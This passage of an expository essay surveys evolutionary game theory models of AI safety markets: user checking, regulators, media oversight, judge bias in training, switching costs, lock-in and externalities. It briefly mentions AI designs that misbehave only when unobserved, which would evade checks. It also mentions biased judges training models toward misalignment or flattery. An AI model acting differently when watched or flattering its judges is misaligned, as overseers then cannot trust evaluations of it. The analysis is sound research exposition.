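| Long-run outcome | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts | μ < 0: an unsafe system is worse than none |
| Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts | μ > 0 and v < c: an unsafe system is better than none, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
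| Developers are safe and everybody adopts | v > c: the penalty exceeds the cost of safety |

Where nobody adopts, the market has shrunk much as Akerlof's does. Where everybody adopts unsafe systems, users knowingly take a poor system because it beats having none, and the model doesn't let them choose another developer. Nobody checks in any of the three outcomes, and the monitoring cost does not appear in the conditions for these outcomes, but it does affect how the market reaches an outcome and how long that takes.

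### Why checking erodes

When developers are safe and nearly all users check every round, checkers get 3.5 and blind adopters get 4, because blind adopters use the same safe systems without paying to check them. Blind adoption spreads, but developers have no reason to change until blind adopters make up 84% of users. At that share, an unsafe developer's average income, 0.35 + 3.15 times the share of blind adopters, reaches the 3 that a safe developer earns. If blind adopters start at 10%, they reach 84% in about 7.7 time units. After that, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones, and other developers copy them.

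If the checkers check less often once a developer has earned their trust, they discipline developers just as well, and checking reduces their own payoff by less than half as much. The blind adopters' advantage falls from 0.5 to about 0.24, and the same erosion takes 16 time units. It still happens because even occasional checks reduce the checkers' payoff.

A penalty above the cost of safety removes the danger. With a penalty of v = 1.5, an unsafe developer earns 2.5 from blind adopters and a safe one earns 3, so users can stop checking without harm. In the model, unsafe developers pay the penalty whether or not the user checks, so v is best read as an average. For example, a 5% chance of a fine of 30 counts as 1.5.

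Checking is still useful under such a penalty because, when unsafe systems do net harm, a market in which nobody adopts AI is also stable. Suppose v = 1.5 and most users have given up on AI. Safety costs a developer 1 even if nobody adopts, so it is profitable only if enough people do. If the remaining users adopt without checking, they must make up over two thirds of the population before safe developers earn more than unsafe ones. If they check every round, 27% is enough, so a minority of careful users can bring the market back to safe products.

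When the penalty is lower than the cost of safety, the erosion of safety can reverse but not stop permanently. As unsafe developers become more common, blind adopters do worse and checking becomes worthwhile again. In the example, this happens only when about half of all developers are unsafe, and by then users may prefer to give up on AI. Bashir and colleagues simulated such a market with a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5. With a monitoring cost of 0.5, checking and safety rose and fell in cycles. With a monitoring cost of 1, most users at first adopted blindly, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology.

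When checks were cheap, developers in the same simulations became safe and stayed safe. Bashir and colleagues take this as support for keeping monitoring costs low. But their stability conditions imply that safety can't last forever in that market, because the penalty is still lower than the cost of safety and users who adopt without checking still save a little. Cheap checks slow the decline in safety, perhaps enough to matter in practice, but they can't replace a large enough penalty.

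Experimentation also helps keep developers safe. Bashir and colleagues simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying, and who pick a strategy at random 1% of the time. At a monitoring cost of 1, a quarter of the benefit from a safe system, enough users kept checking occasionally that most developers stayed safe. At a cost of 2, the market collapsed. When users and developers experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers stayed safe even at that cost. Random choice is wasteful for the person who makes it, but it keeps some users checking when everything seems fine.

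The model optimistically assumes that a check always reveals the truth. The designs described earlier that misbehave only when unobserved would pass every check, so users who trusted the results would be no safer than those who adopted without checking.

### Regulators and reporters

Most people will never test an AI system themselves, so it matters whether someone else has a reason to. Bashir's model takes the penalty as given. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) had earlier addressed who would enforce it by adding a population of regulators, who can enforce the rules at a cost k or save the money. Regulators receive an income of 4 whenever a user adopts, like an auditor funded by a levy on sales. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator a further 0.5.

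Let u be the share of users who adopt and s the share of developers who are safe. In the basic version, a regulator who enforces the rules gains, compared with one who doesn't,

−k − 0.5u(1 − s)

This is always negative. Regulators therefore shirk no matter how large the fine on developers would have been, and developers skip safety. Users then adopt only if an unsafe system is still better than none.

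The obvious remedy is to reward regulators with an amount R for each unsafe developer they catch, which changes the gain to

−k + (R − 0.5)u(1 − s)

With k = 0.5 and R = 2, regulators gain from enforcing if everyone adopts and more than a third of developers are unsafe. But enforcement makes developers safer, which leaves fewer to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe developers return. Alalawi and colleagues find such cycles in their simulations. Regulators who are rewarded for catching offenders have the same problem as users who check, because success removes their reason to continue.

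The cycle breaks if users look at the regulator's record and adopt only where the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator who shirks then loses the income from adoption as well, and the gain from enforcing becomes

4u − k + (R − 0.5)u(1 − s)

When everyone adopts and every developer is safe, this equals 4 − k, where k is the cost of enforcement. At k = 0.5 it is 3.5, so regulators keep enforcing even though every developer is already safe. At k = 5 it is −1, and they stop. Simulations with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators showed the same pattern. Demanding users produced safe development and wide adoption when k was 0.5, for every reward tried, but not when k was 5.

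When enforcement was expensive, demanding users could end up worse off than less demanding ones. If an unsafe system still had some value, demanding users refused it because there was no good regulator, while less demanding users would have adopted it and gained a little. The model also assumes that users know each regulator's record and get this knowledge for free. Following a few regulators is easier than testing every product, but somebody has to compile and publish their records. A regulator funded by general taxes would not lose income when users stay away, so it would not have this incentive.

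Journalists can do some of what regulators do, even without the power to punish. In May 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread through social media and the press, and Google corrected the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, opens with this case. In its model, users can always adopt an AI system, never adopt one, follow a careful news outlet or follow a careless one. The careful outlet charges for its reports and usually judges developers correctly, while the careless one is free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

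With the model's standard values, a safe system is worth 0.4 to a user and an unsafe one is worth −0.8. A developer earns 0.4 from adoption and pays 0.1 for safety. Reports from the careful outlet cost 0.1 and are right 90% of the time. If every user follows them, a safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, and an unsafe one earns 0.04 from users misled by wrong reports. If every user adopts blindly, the unsafe developer earns 0.4 and the safe one 0.3. Safety becomes more profitable for developers once about 31% of users follow the careful outlet and the rest adopt blindly.

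The erosion is the same as before. When all developers are safe, blind adopters get 0.4 and readers get 0.26, partly because reports have a cost and partly because false alarms lead readers to reject good products. Readership declines, unsafe developers return, and careful reporting becomes valuable again. Since the model has no penalty, safety with universal adoption is never stable. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the replicator equation from about 1.17 million starting mixtures. In 38.6% of them the market collapsed, with only unsafe developers left and no adopters. Safety also broke down when it cost developers more than about 0.25 or when reports cost users more than about 0.35. In smaller simulated populations, where users and developers sometimes tried a strategy at random, markets regularly recovered even from complete collapse.

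The results may understate how much information users get, since users can also warn one another for free. They may also overstate the quality of that information. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that real outlets can be biased for or against AI and that readers must often choose between conflicting reports.

### Language models in the same roles

In the models so far, strategies spread only because they earn higher payoffs. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave the payoffs from the regulator model to language models and let them choose strategies. Three copies of the same language model played a user, a developer and a regulator, without communicating. The researchers tested GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both released in 2024, in single games and in games of ten rounds.

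In single games, the rule that users adopt only under a regulator with a good record had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral Large. With GPT-4o, the rule increased adoption, safe development and enforcement, even when enforcement was expensive. Without it, GPT-4o mostly declined to adopt when playing the user. Mistral Large often chose adoption, safety and enforcement without the rule, including when enforcement was expensive. With the rule, its games typically resulted in no adoption, unsafe development and no enforcement, even when enforcement was cheap.

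Repeating the game changed the results again. Over ten rounds without the rule, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first but less over time, while its users adopted little throughout. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped in the early rounds and then recovered. When the researchers assigned personalities, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, in single games with the rule, play with both models mostly ended in no adoption and unsafe development.

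Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that training data about real regulators and companies influenced the choices. The experiment doesn't test the evolutionary prediction directly, since no strategy gained share by being copied. It shows how differently two language models can respond to the same written payoffs, and gives little reason to use either in place of human users.

### Selection for apparent value

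Selection by perceived payoff begins before a product reaches its users. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training strengthens whatever they prefer. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) applies the replicator equation to this process. Two populations of models compete for a judge's approval, and each model's answers are either aligned with human intentions or misaligned. The judge prefers aligned answers to misaligned ones, with occasional mistakes. If both answers are aligned or both are misaligned, the judge chooses by other qualities, such as brevity or an authoritative tone.

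If the judge splits these ties evenly and makes few mistakes, an aligned model always wins more often than a misaligned one would in its place, and both populations become aligned. A strong bias can change this. For example, a judge might make mistakes 10% of the time but favour one population's style so strongly that the other wins only 5% of comparisons between two aligned answers. The disfavoured models would then do better with misaligned answers, which win 10% of the time by mistake. Mattsson concludes that a biased judge trains one of the populations to be misaligned.

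The payoffs in the paper support that conclusion if the bias affects only pairs of aligned answers. If the bias is equally strong for pairs of misaligned answers, which is the condition Mattsson gives, the same payoffs produce endless cycles. The mechanism is also somewhat artificial, because the judge must choose the disfavoured model's bad answers more often than its good ones. The paper also makes a simpler and more useful observation, that a judge comparing two accurate answers can't reward accuracy and so rewards presentation. A taste for flattery, which researchers have measured in real users, can enter training this way.

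Adoption can be a poor guide to value even when users judge a system correctly. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act for a user without review. The user and the agent each have some information that the other lacks. The user delegates each kind of task they can recognise if the agent does better on it, on average, than they would. The loss from a mistake is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one.

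An invented shopping example shows how the more widely used agent can be the less helpful one. The user knows whether a purchase is routine or seasonal, and the agent knows whether the market is slack or tight. All four combinations are equally likely, and the right price to offer for each is as follows.

| | Slack market | Tight market |
|---|---|---|
| Routine purchase | 20 | 21 |
| Seasonal purchase | 10 | 31 |

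Without help, the user's best offer is 20.5 for either kind of purchase, and the average loss is 0.25 on routine purchases and 110.25 on seasonal ones. Suppose one agent offers 10 in a slack market and 31 in a tight one. It has no loss on seasonal purchases but a loss of 100 on routine ones, so the user delegates only the seasonal ones, and the average loss over all purchases is 0.125. Another agent offers 20 and 21. It has no loss on routine purchases and a loss of 100 on seasonal ones, which is still lower than the user's 110.25. The user therefore delegates everything to it, so it gets twice as much use as the first agent, but the average loss is 50, which is 400 times as high.

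Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the most adopted agent and the most helpful one can be arbitrarily large. Their result assumes that a firm designs its agent for adoption and that users have no other agent to choose from. If both agents were on sale, a user who compared overall results would pick the specialist, and so would anyone who copied that user. But if developers copy whichever agent handles the most tasks, the generalist spreads, even though users are just as well informed.

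## Switching costs, feedback and lock-in

A user may keep their current assistant even if they know a rival is better. Switching would mean losing the connections to their files, the preferences they have taught it and their familiarity with its quirks. This loss is the switching cost, k, measured in the same units as the payoffs.

The Fermi rule can take it into account with one change. Write F(z) for the rule's probability of copying a design that leads by z. With a switching cost, a user copies a rival that leads by d with probability F(d − k). In the running example the safe assistant leads by 2 when users see and bear all the harm. An unsafe user who meets a safe one then switches with probability F(2 − k), a safe user who meets an unsafe one switches with probability F(−2 − k), and the safe share x follows

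x′ = x(1 − x)[F(2 − k) − F(−2 − k)]

The term in brackets is the net flow towards the safe design. The table gives its size and the time the safe design takes to grow from 1% to 50% of the market.

| Switching cost | Net flow, β = 1 | Time, β = 1 | Net flow, β = 5 | Time, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.76 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| k = 1 | 0.68 | 6.7 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| k = 3 | 0.26 | 17.5 | 0.007 | 687 |

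At β = 5 users respond sharply to payoffs, so a switching cost below the lead hardly slows switching, and one above it nearly stops it. At β = 1 enough users misjudge the comparison and switch anyway, which here benefits them. The users who stay are short-sighted. Switching would lose them 3 once but gain them 2 in every later period, so anyone who looked two periods ahead would switch.

The cost k appears in both terms of the bracket, so it changes how fast the market moves but not its direction. Whichever design has the market keeps it for longer, whether or not it is the better one. Suppose the safe design has 99% of users and an unsafe rival arrives whose harm nobody can see, so that it seems to lead by 1. At β = 1, the rival takes about 10 time units to reach half the market if there is no switching cost, and about 45 if k = 3. Switching costs can therefore keep people with a harmful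 assistant for longer, but they also give people time to discover what is wrong with its replacement.

In a small market, a switching cost improves a better newcomer's chances because its first few adopters are also reluctant to leave. With 100 users and β = 1, a switching cost of 3 raises the chance from 0.86 to 0.98 that a single adopter of the safe design starts a takeover, but the takeover is much slower.

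### New users, and what happens when they run out

People who have never used an assistant face no switching cost, so they help the better design spread. Suppose that in each time unit 5% of users leave and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer asks two users at random and, if their designs differ, chooses between them by the Fermi rule with the switching cost set to zero. This adds 0.05[F(2) − F(−2)] to the net flow. At β = 5 and k = 3, the flow rises from 0.007 to 0.057, and the safe design reaches half the market in 81 time units instead of 687.

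Newcomers help only if they compare systems. If each one copies the first user they meet, they reproduce the existing shares. There is some reason to doubt that newcomers will compare. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, found that social information had little effect on people's beliefs about the quality of AI, and they attribute its influence on take-up to social pressure. Their experiments concern whether people want AI rather than which system they pick, but a newcomer who adopts AI to fit in seems unlikely to compare systems.

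Many new users have entered the market so far. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* uses app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It finds that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another. The researchers warn that this coexistence may fade as growth slows, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026).

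The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, shows how quickly the supply of newcomers can dry up. If A is the share of eventual users who have already adopted a product, then

A′ = (p + qA)(1 − A)

where p captures adoption prompted by advertising or news, and q captures adoption through contact with existing users. Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year as an illustration. When half the eventual users have adopted, a year's newcomers amount to 23% of existing users. At 90% adoption the figure is 4%, and at 99% it is 0.4%. A switching cost that makes little difference in a growing market can therefore freeze a mature one.

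Bass's original model has one product, and its adopters never leave. RAND's April 2026 working paper, *Multi-Ecosystem Competition in Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Diffusion*, adds rival AI systems and switching between them. According to *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote for Pascal's newsletter, adoption in the RAND model depends on "relative net value", which is what users think a system is worth, minus its cost, compared with the alternatives. Expensive frontier systems, cheap ones and specialised ones can all grow at once because users want different things. Early entrants benefit from familiarity and integration with other software, but they keep their lead only while they remain good enough. Switching costs delay change but don't determine the final outcome, which agrees with the equation above.

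The summary in Pascal's newsletter also warns that measures to speed up AI adoption in general can strengthen a system the government didn't mean to help, if that system captures most of the growth. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted safer assistants to spread should favour them specifically, for example in its own purchasing, because a general AI subsidy would mostly add users to whichever design was already attracting them.

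### Increasing returns

Switching costs alone only delay the spread of a better design, but increasing returns, where a design improves as more people adopt it, can keep the better design from winning out. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers with different tastes arrive one at a time in random order, choose between two technologies and never switch.

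In an invented example, half of all customers value a safe assistant 2 units more than its unsafe rival, and the other half value the unsafe one 1 unit more. Each adoption makes the chosen assistant worth 0.1 units more to everyone who comes later. At first, all customers follow their own taste, and the gap between the two user counts fluctuates. Once the safe assistant is more than 10 users ahead, even customers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, so its lead can only grow. The unsafe assistant needs a lead of more than 20 users to lock in the market in the same way.

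The safe assistant has a 21/32 chance, or about 66%, of taking the whole market. In the other 34% of cases, the assistant that customers value less on average takes it because of the order in which early customers happened to arrive. The outcome is settled after 231 customers on average, which is very early in a market of millions.

Economists disagree about how often this has happened in real markets. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there is only poor evidence that a better keyboard was available in the most famous supposed case, QWERTY. Early positions in a technology market can also be less secure than they are in Arthur's model. *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that Windows Mobile and BlackBerry changed places in the smartphone market while Apple's iOS was expanding in 2007 and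 2008.

Switching costs make increasing returns harder to overcome. In the earlier version of the running example, with a bonus of up to 3 for having what others have, the safe design's lead at share x is 6x − 1, so its tipping share is 1/6. If there is also a switching cost of 3 and users compare precisely, unsafe users move only if 6x − 1 is greater than 3, which requires the safe design to have over two thirds of the market. Safe users never move, because the unsafe design can lead by at most 1. At any share below two thirds, existing users therefore stay with their design, and only newcomers can shift the market. They shift it towards the safe design if its share is above 1/6 and away from it if its share is below 1/6.

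*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such early-mover effects by simulation. Ten simulated users chose which language models to ask factual questions. They came to prefer models that had answered them correctly, but occasionally tried others. Qwen3, the most accurate model, received 58% of the queries in the second half if it had been available from the start, but only 36% if it joined halfway through. Some of this large gap may be due to chance, since there were only ten users, and a longer run might have closed it.

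Kim and colleagues also suggest that a newcomer struggles to enter an already concentrated market, but the evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek V3.2, a model of middling accuracy, joined such a market late and got 12.0% of queries, about one percentage point less than a share proportional to its accuracy. In the run where it was present from the start, it got slightly less, 11.6%, over the same period.

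It is unclear whether AI markets have strong increasing returns. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts the older view that markets for information goods tend towards concentration with a newer argument that AI models are an exception, because users can switch easily, network effects are small and rivals' capabilities converge quickly. Using card data, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that the major providers keep only 20% to 45% of paying customers from one year to the next, which supports the point about switching for consumers. Switching may be harder for businesses. MIT FutureTech suggests in *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* that trying out models may be expensive and that users may have built applications around a particular one. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni and colleagues (2025) describe firms that deal with several providers at once,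 probably because earlier technologies had locked them in.

The feedback could also come from developers. Another RAND report describes how AI capability, deployment and reinvestment might reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up. This could happen even if users were willing to switch, because the leader's product would keep getting further ahead.

### When the better learner wins

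AI systems also improve by learning from their users, so a system without users can't improve this way. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) studies two firms that learn from their users. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks a firm. The firm then chooses an action, such as which search results to show, and observes how well it works. It can choose the action that looks best so far, or explore by trying another to learn how well that one works. Exploring may make the service worse for current users but better for later ones.

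The outcome depends on how sharply users respond to small differences in quality. In an invented example, both firms know a way of answering that satisfies 60% of users, and an untested way is equally likely to satisfy 90% or 10%. The first user on whom a firm tries the new way has only a 50% chance of being satisfied. If the trial succeeds, the new way has an 82% chance of satisfying the next user, and if it fails, the firm can return to the old way. From its second user onwards, the exploring firm therefore offers an average satisfaction chance of 71%.

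If every user picks the firm with the higher expected quality, the exploring firm never gets its first user, because its expected quality is 50% and the other firm's is 60%. Mansour and colleagues prove that under this rule a firm's best strategy is never to explore on purpose, even though it may then never discover better actions.

Now suppose one user in ten picks a firm at random. Users in the model can't see how earlier users fared, but they know both firms' methods and how many people came before them. By the fourteenth arrival, the exploring firm has probably had at least one random customer, so its expected quality passes 60%, and it wins everyone who isn't choosing at random. Mansour and colleagues show that a sufficiently better learner generally wins in this way after an initial phase. However, a better learner sometimes loses, because a firm can beat any learning method by mixing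 that method with one that never explores.

Under a third rule, the probability of choosing a firm changes smoothly with the difference in quality, much as in the Fermi rule. The better learner then wins under weaker conditions but gains less, since both firms typically end up with about half the users. Mansour and colleagues summarise the pattern as an inverted U, in which firms have most reason to adopt good learning methods when users respond to quality but do not always choose the better firm.

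This matters for safe designs that start out too cautious, such as an assistant that at first refuses many harmless requests and learns from use which ones it can grant. If users abandon any product that falls slightly behind, the assistant may never get the chance to learn. Switching costs help an established developer, whose users will put up with a period of experiment, but not a newcomer with no users to keep. Imitation among users might help the newcomer more. Mansour and colleagues assume that users don't hear about one another's experiences, and leave open what would happen if they did.

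### Retraining on the users who stay

A model that learns from its users can also change which people use it. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) applies evolutionary game theory to groups of users instead of designs. A group's fitness is the accuracy of the predictions it gets from a model. Groups that get more accurate predictions grow, as satisfied users invite their friends, and groups that get less accurate ones shrink.

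Suppose a developer trains a model once, and it is right 90% of the time for group A and 80% for group B. If the groups start out equal in size, overall accuracy is 85%. As B's members leave, overall accuracy climbs to 90% although the model hasn't changed, so a developer who watched only the average would think the product was improving. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that, for any model trained once, overall accuracy never falls in the long run and the group that the model served best at the start takes over.

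Retraining does not necessarily save the smaller group. If groups A and B want the same answers to 80% of questions and opposite answers to the rest, and the model can't distinguish between them, the most accurate model gives the larger group's answers. The larger group then gets 100% accuracy and the smaller one 80%. The larger group grows, and the next round of training favours it again. An even split could in principle last, but the slightest imbalance ends it. Saig and Rosenfeld show that with unlimited data and computing power, coexistence between groups is always unstable in this way.

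Coexistence is stable only if a group that shrinks starts getting better predictions than the others. Saig and Rosenfeld show that imperfect training can cause this when models overfit limited data, when the training data has more labelling errors in one category than another, or when training minimises a stand-in for the number of errors. Developers routinely use such stand-ins because the error count itself is hard to minimise, and a stand-in can give badly served users more weight than their numbers would.

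At any equilibrium where several groups remain, they all get equally accurate predictions. Saig and Rosenfeld point out that this apparent fairness may exist only because other groups left earlier. Something similar could happen with safety. If the users who mind an assistant's unsafe behaviour leave, a developer who retrains on feedback from those who remain will find fewer and fewer complaints.

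### Platforms that choose the model

Many people use AI through a design tool or an office program, and the company behind it decides which model to run. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyses a market with three layers, in which developers supply models, each platform picks one, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they get.

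In their worked example there are two platforms and two equally common types of user, A and B. The models have these scores.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

While only models 1 and 2 exist, one platform serves type A with model 1 and the other serves type B with model 2. Average quality is 0.85. When model 3 arrives, the first platform adopts it because it raises quality for type A from 0.90 to 0.91. The second platform earns 0.40 by serving type B with model 2, but would earn 0.42 by adopting model 3 and splitting both types equally with the first platform. It switches, and average quality falls to 0.84. Users would have been best off with models 2 and 3 side by side, at 0.855, but neither platform gains by going back to model 2.

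If type B stands for people who care more about safety, a model that suited them has disappeared from every platform while its developer was still offering it, and they can't bring it back by sharing what they know. Wei and colleagues also show that one model is more likely to take over when most users are of one type. If a model leads by 0.1 among the main type and differs from its rivals by no more than 0.1 for anyone else, it can hold every platform once the main type makes up two thirds of users.

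When people use a model through a platform, the switching costs that matter are the platform's own, such as the work of testing a new model and rewriting software built around the old one. The platform can replace its model overnight without its users having to move their files or learn a new program, so a safe design could gain or lose millions of users through one company's decision. Chance also matters more because there are few platforms, as it does in any small population.

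## Harm to others: selection when users do not bear the cost

In the running example so far, assistants have harmed only their own users, even when those users failed to notice. But an assistant that overloads a website or writes fake reviews mostly hurts other people. Economists call such harm a negative externality.

Now suppose that the harm of 3 from each unsafe assistant spreads evenly over everyone in the market. If x is the share of users with the safe design, everyone suffers a harm of 3(1 − x), whichever design they use. A user of the unsafe design gets 5 − 3(1 − x), and a user of the safe design gets 4 − 3(1 − x).

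The harm is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when users compare them. The unsafe design's payoff is 1 higher at every market share, and the replicator equation becomes x′ = −x(1 − x). The unsafe design takes over from any share above zero. Everyone then gets 5 − 3 = 2, although they could all have had 4 with the safe design.

Each user who switches to the unsafe design gains 1 but causes harm of 3, nearly all of it to others. The average payoff in the market is 2 + 2x, so it falls with every switch.

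### Why better information is not enough

When users bore the harm themselves, the safe design spread if they noticed more than a third of it. When everyone shares the harm and users notice a fraction q of it, the perceived payoffs are 5 − 3q(1 − x) for the unsafe design and 4 − 3q(1 − x) for the safe one. The unsafe design's perceived payoff is higher by 1 for any q, so even perfect information does not change what self-interested users choose.

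*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with the ice hockey player Teddy Green, who suffered a severe head injury from a stick. Afterward, another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. A player who goes without a helmet bears the risk of injury himself, but many players also thought that wearing one would put them at a disadvantage.

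In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by acting selfishly, but both do worse when both are selfish than when neither is. Schelling extends this to any number of people. An important quantity in his version is the smallest number who would gain by showing restraint together while everyone else carried on as before. In the running example, safe users get 4 − 3(1 − x) = 1 + 3x, which is more than 2 once x is above 1/3. Just over a third of users could therefore benefit from agreeing to use the safe design.

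The agreement is hard to hold together. If 40% of users join, members get 2.2 each and non-members get 3.2. Members who copy whoever gets more will leave, although they were better off with the agreement than with no agreement.

### Putting the harm into the user's payoff

Liability or a tax can change the outcome by charging users for the harm they cause. If each user of the unsafe design pays L, the safe design leads by L − 1, so it spreads when the charge covers more than a third of the harm. A charge of 3 restores the lead of 2 that the safe design had when users bore all the harm. The government can give everyone an equal share of the revenue without affecting the result.

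A tax well below the full harm is enough here only because every user gives up the same benefit, 1, by choosing safety. If some users would give up 2, they would not choose safety under a tax of 1.5, even though their assistants do harm of 3. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that a tax set below the external cost leaves part of the harm unpriced.

Concern for others can have the same effect as a charge. A user who gives harm to others a weight w, and notices a fraction q of it, prefers the safe design if 3wq is greater than 1. Information therefore matters again for such users. Someone who cares half as much about other people's losses as about their own must notice more than two thirds of the harm to prefer the safe design.

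A regulator who sets a charge may not know how much users gain from the unsafe design. Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, shows that the regulator can manage without this knowledge by varying the charge with users' current choices. Suppose the harm to each person is 3u², where u is the share of unsafe users, so harm accelerates as the unsafe design spreads. Each further unsafe user adds harm of 6u. If the regulator charges unsafe users 6u and keeps updating the charge, the unsafe design's payoff advantage falls from 1 to 1 − 6u, and its share settles at 1/6. The average payoff before the charge, 4 + u − 3u², is highest at that share. If users gained 2 from the unsafe design instead of 1, its share would settle at 1/3 under the same rule, and that would be the best share.

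The classical approach, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, sets a fixed charge equal to the added harm at the best outcome. In this example that charge is 1, which would cancel the unsafe design's lead at every share and so give users no reason to move towards 1/6. Sandholm proves that the variable charge leads to the efficient outcome under a wide range of adjustment rules, provided a condition holds. In this example, the condition is that each further unsafe user does at least as much harm as the one before. The regulator needs to know how much harm the design causes, but not what users want.

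The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms fall on third parties. The report gives the example of a system that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent. The cost of developing the product does not include the harm to the victim. The harmful output is also exactly what the user wants, so telling the user more about the system would not help the victim.

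Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can close the gap. Victims can already sue, but they may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among model developers, application builders, users and the firms that deploy the systems. Suppose that in the running example courts identify the responsible user in one case out of five and order full compensation of 3. The expected charge is 0.6, less than the benefit of 1 from the unsafe design, so the unsafe design still takes over. Courts would have to award more than 5 in each successful case to reverse this.

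Charging developers can also work if they pass the cost on in their prices. However, according to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a provider whose model other firms build on may underinvest in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefits. *Delegation Rights* (2026) concludes that user control over agents generally gives too little incentive to reduce risks to third parties unless liability rules, transfers or certification requirements make up the difference.

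### Who the harm reaches

Harm rarely falls evenly. The table shows what happens in the running example when some people bear more of it than others.

| Who bears the harm | Harm to a safe user | Harm to an unsafe user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user who causes it | 0 | 3 | Safe takes over, everyone gets 4 |
| Everyone equally | 3(1 − x) | 3(1 − x) | Unsafe takes over, everyone gets 2 |
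| Safe users more than unsafe users | 3(1 − x) | 2(1 − x) | Unsafe takes over faster, everyone gets 3 |
| Unsafe users more than safe users | 1 − x | 3(1 − x) | Half the market is safe, everyone gets 3.5 |

When a design mainly harms people who chose a different one, they have a further reason to switch to it. An aggressive negotiating agent might have this effect if it exploits cautious agents more easily than aggressive ones. Nagler (2010), in *Negative Externalities, Competition, and Consumer Choice*, studies such markets and finds that pricing can sometimes reverse the effect, so that greater harm to non-buyers reduces sales of the product that causes it.

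The number of people who share the harm also matters. Suppose the harm from each unsafe assistant falls equally on a group of n people, including its user, that groups form at random, and that users compare payoffs across the whole market. Users of both designs meet the same mix of other people on average, but an unsafe user always bears 3/n in harm from their own assistant. The unsafe design therefore leads by 1 − 3/n. In groups of two, the safe design leads by 0.5. The unsafe design leads by 0.25 in groups of four and by 0.95 in groups of 64, almost as much as in an unlimited market.

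### Language models in social dilemmas

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied the effect of group size using strategies written by language models. The study was partly motivated by web crawlers that have knocked small code-hosting sites offline while collecting AI training data. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Half the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, using those words or synonyms such as "opportunistic" and "altruistic". The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into code. They produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, for a total of 9,216.

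Each game lasts 20 rounds. Players learn how many others cooperated in earlier rounds but not who, and they can't communicate.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 or contributes it. Contributions double in value and the whole group shares them equally. A player who keeps the 1 always earns 1 more in that round than a contributor in the same group, which is the same lead as in the running example.
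- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Players who do not contribute also keep 1.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, and each takes either a moderate amount or twice as much. The stock regrows if enough players hold back, but if everyone takes the larger amount in the same round, it is gone for good.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation, the users played four games in random groups. Each user then compared their total payoff with another user's and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule. They did not copy the exact strategy, since people seldom know their assistant's strategy. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1 and β was 1, so even the largest possible gap made copying only 73% likely. Users also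 occasionally changed model or attitude at random.

The table gives the average shares after 2,000 generations. Under each model, the first figure is the percentage of users with the collective attitude and the second is the percentage with the selfish one. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest possible (100%).

| Game and group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | All collective users | Welfare |
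|---|---|---|---|---|---|
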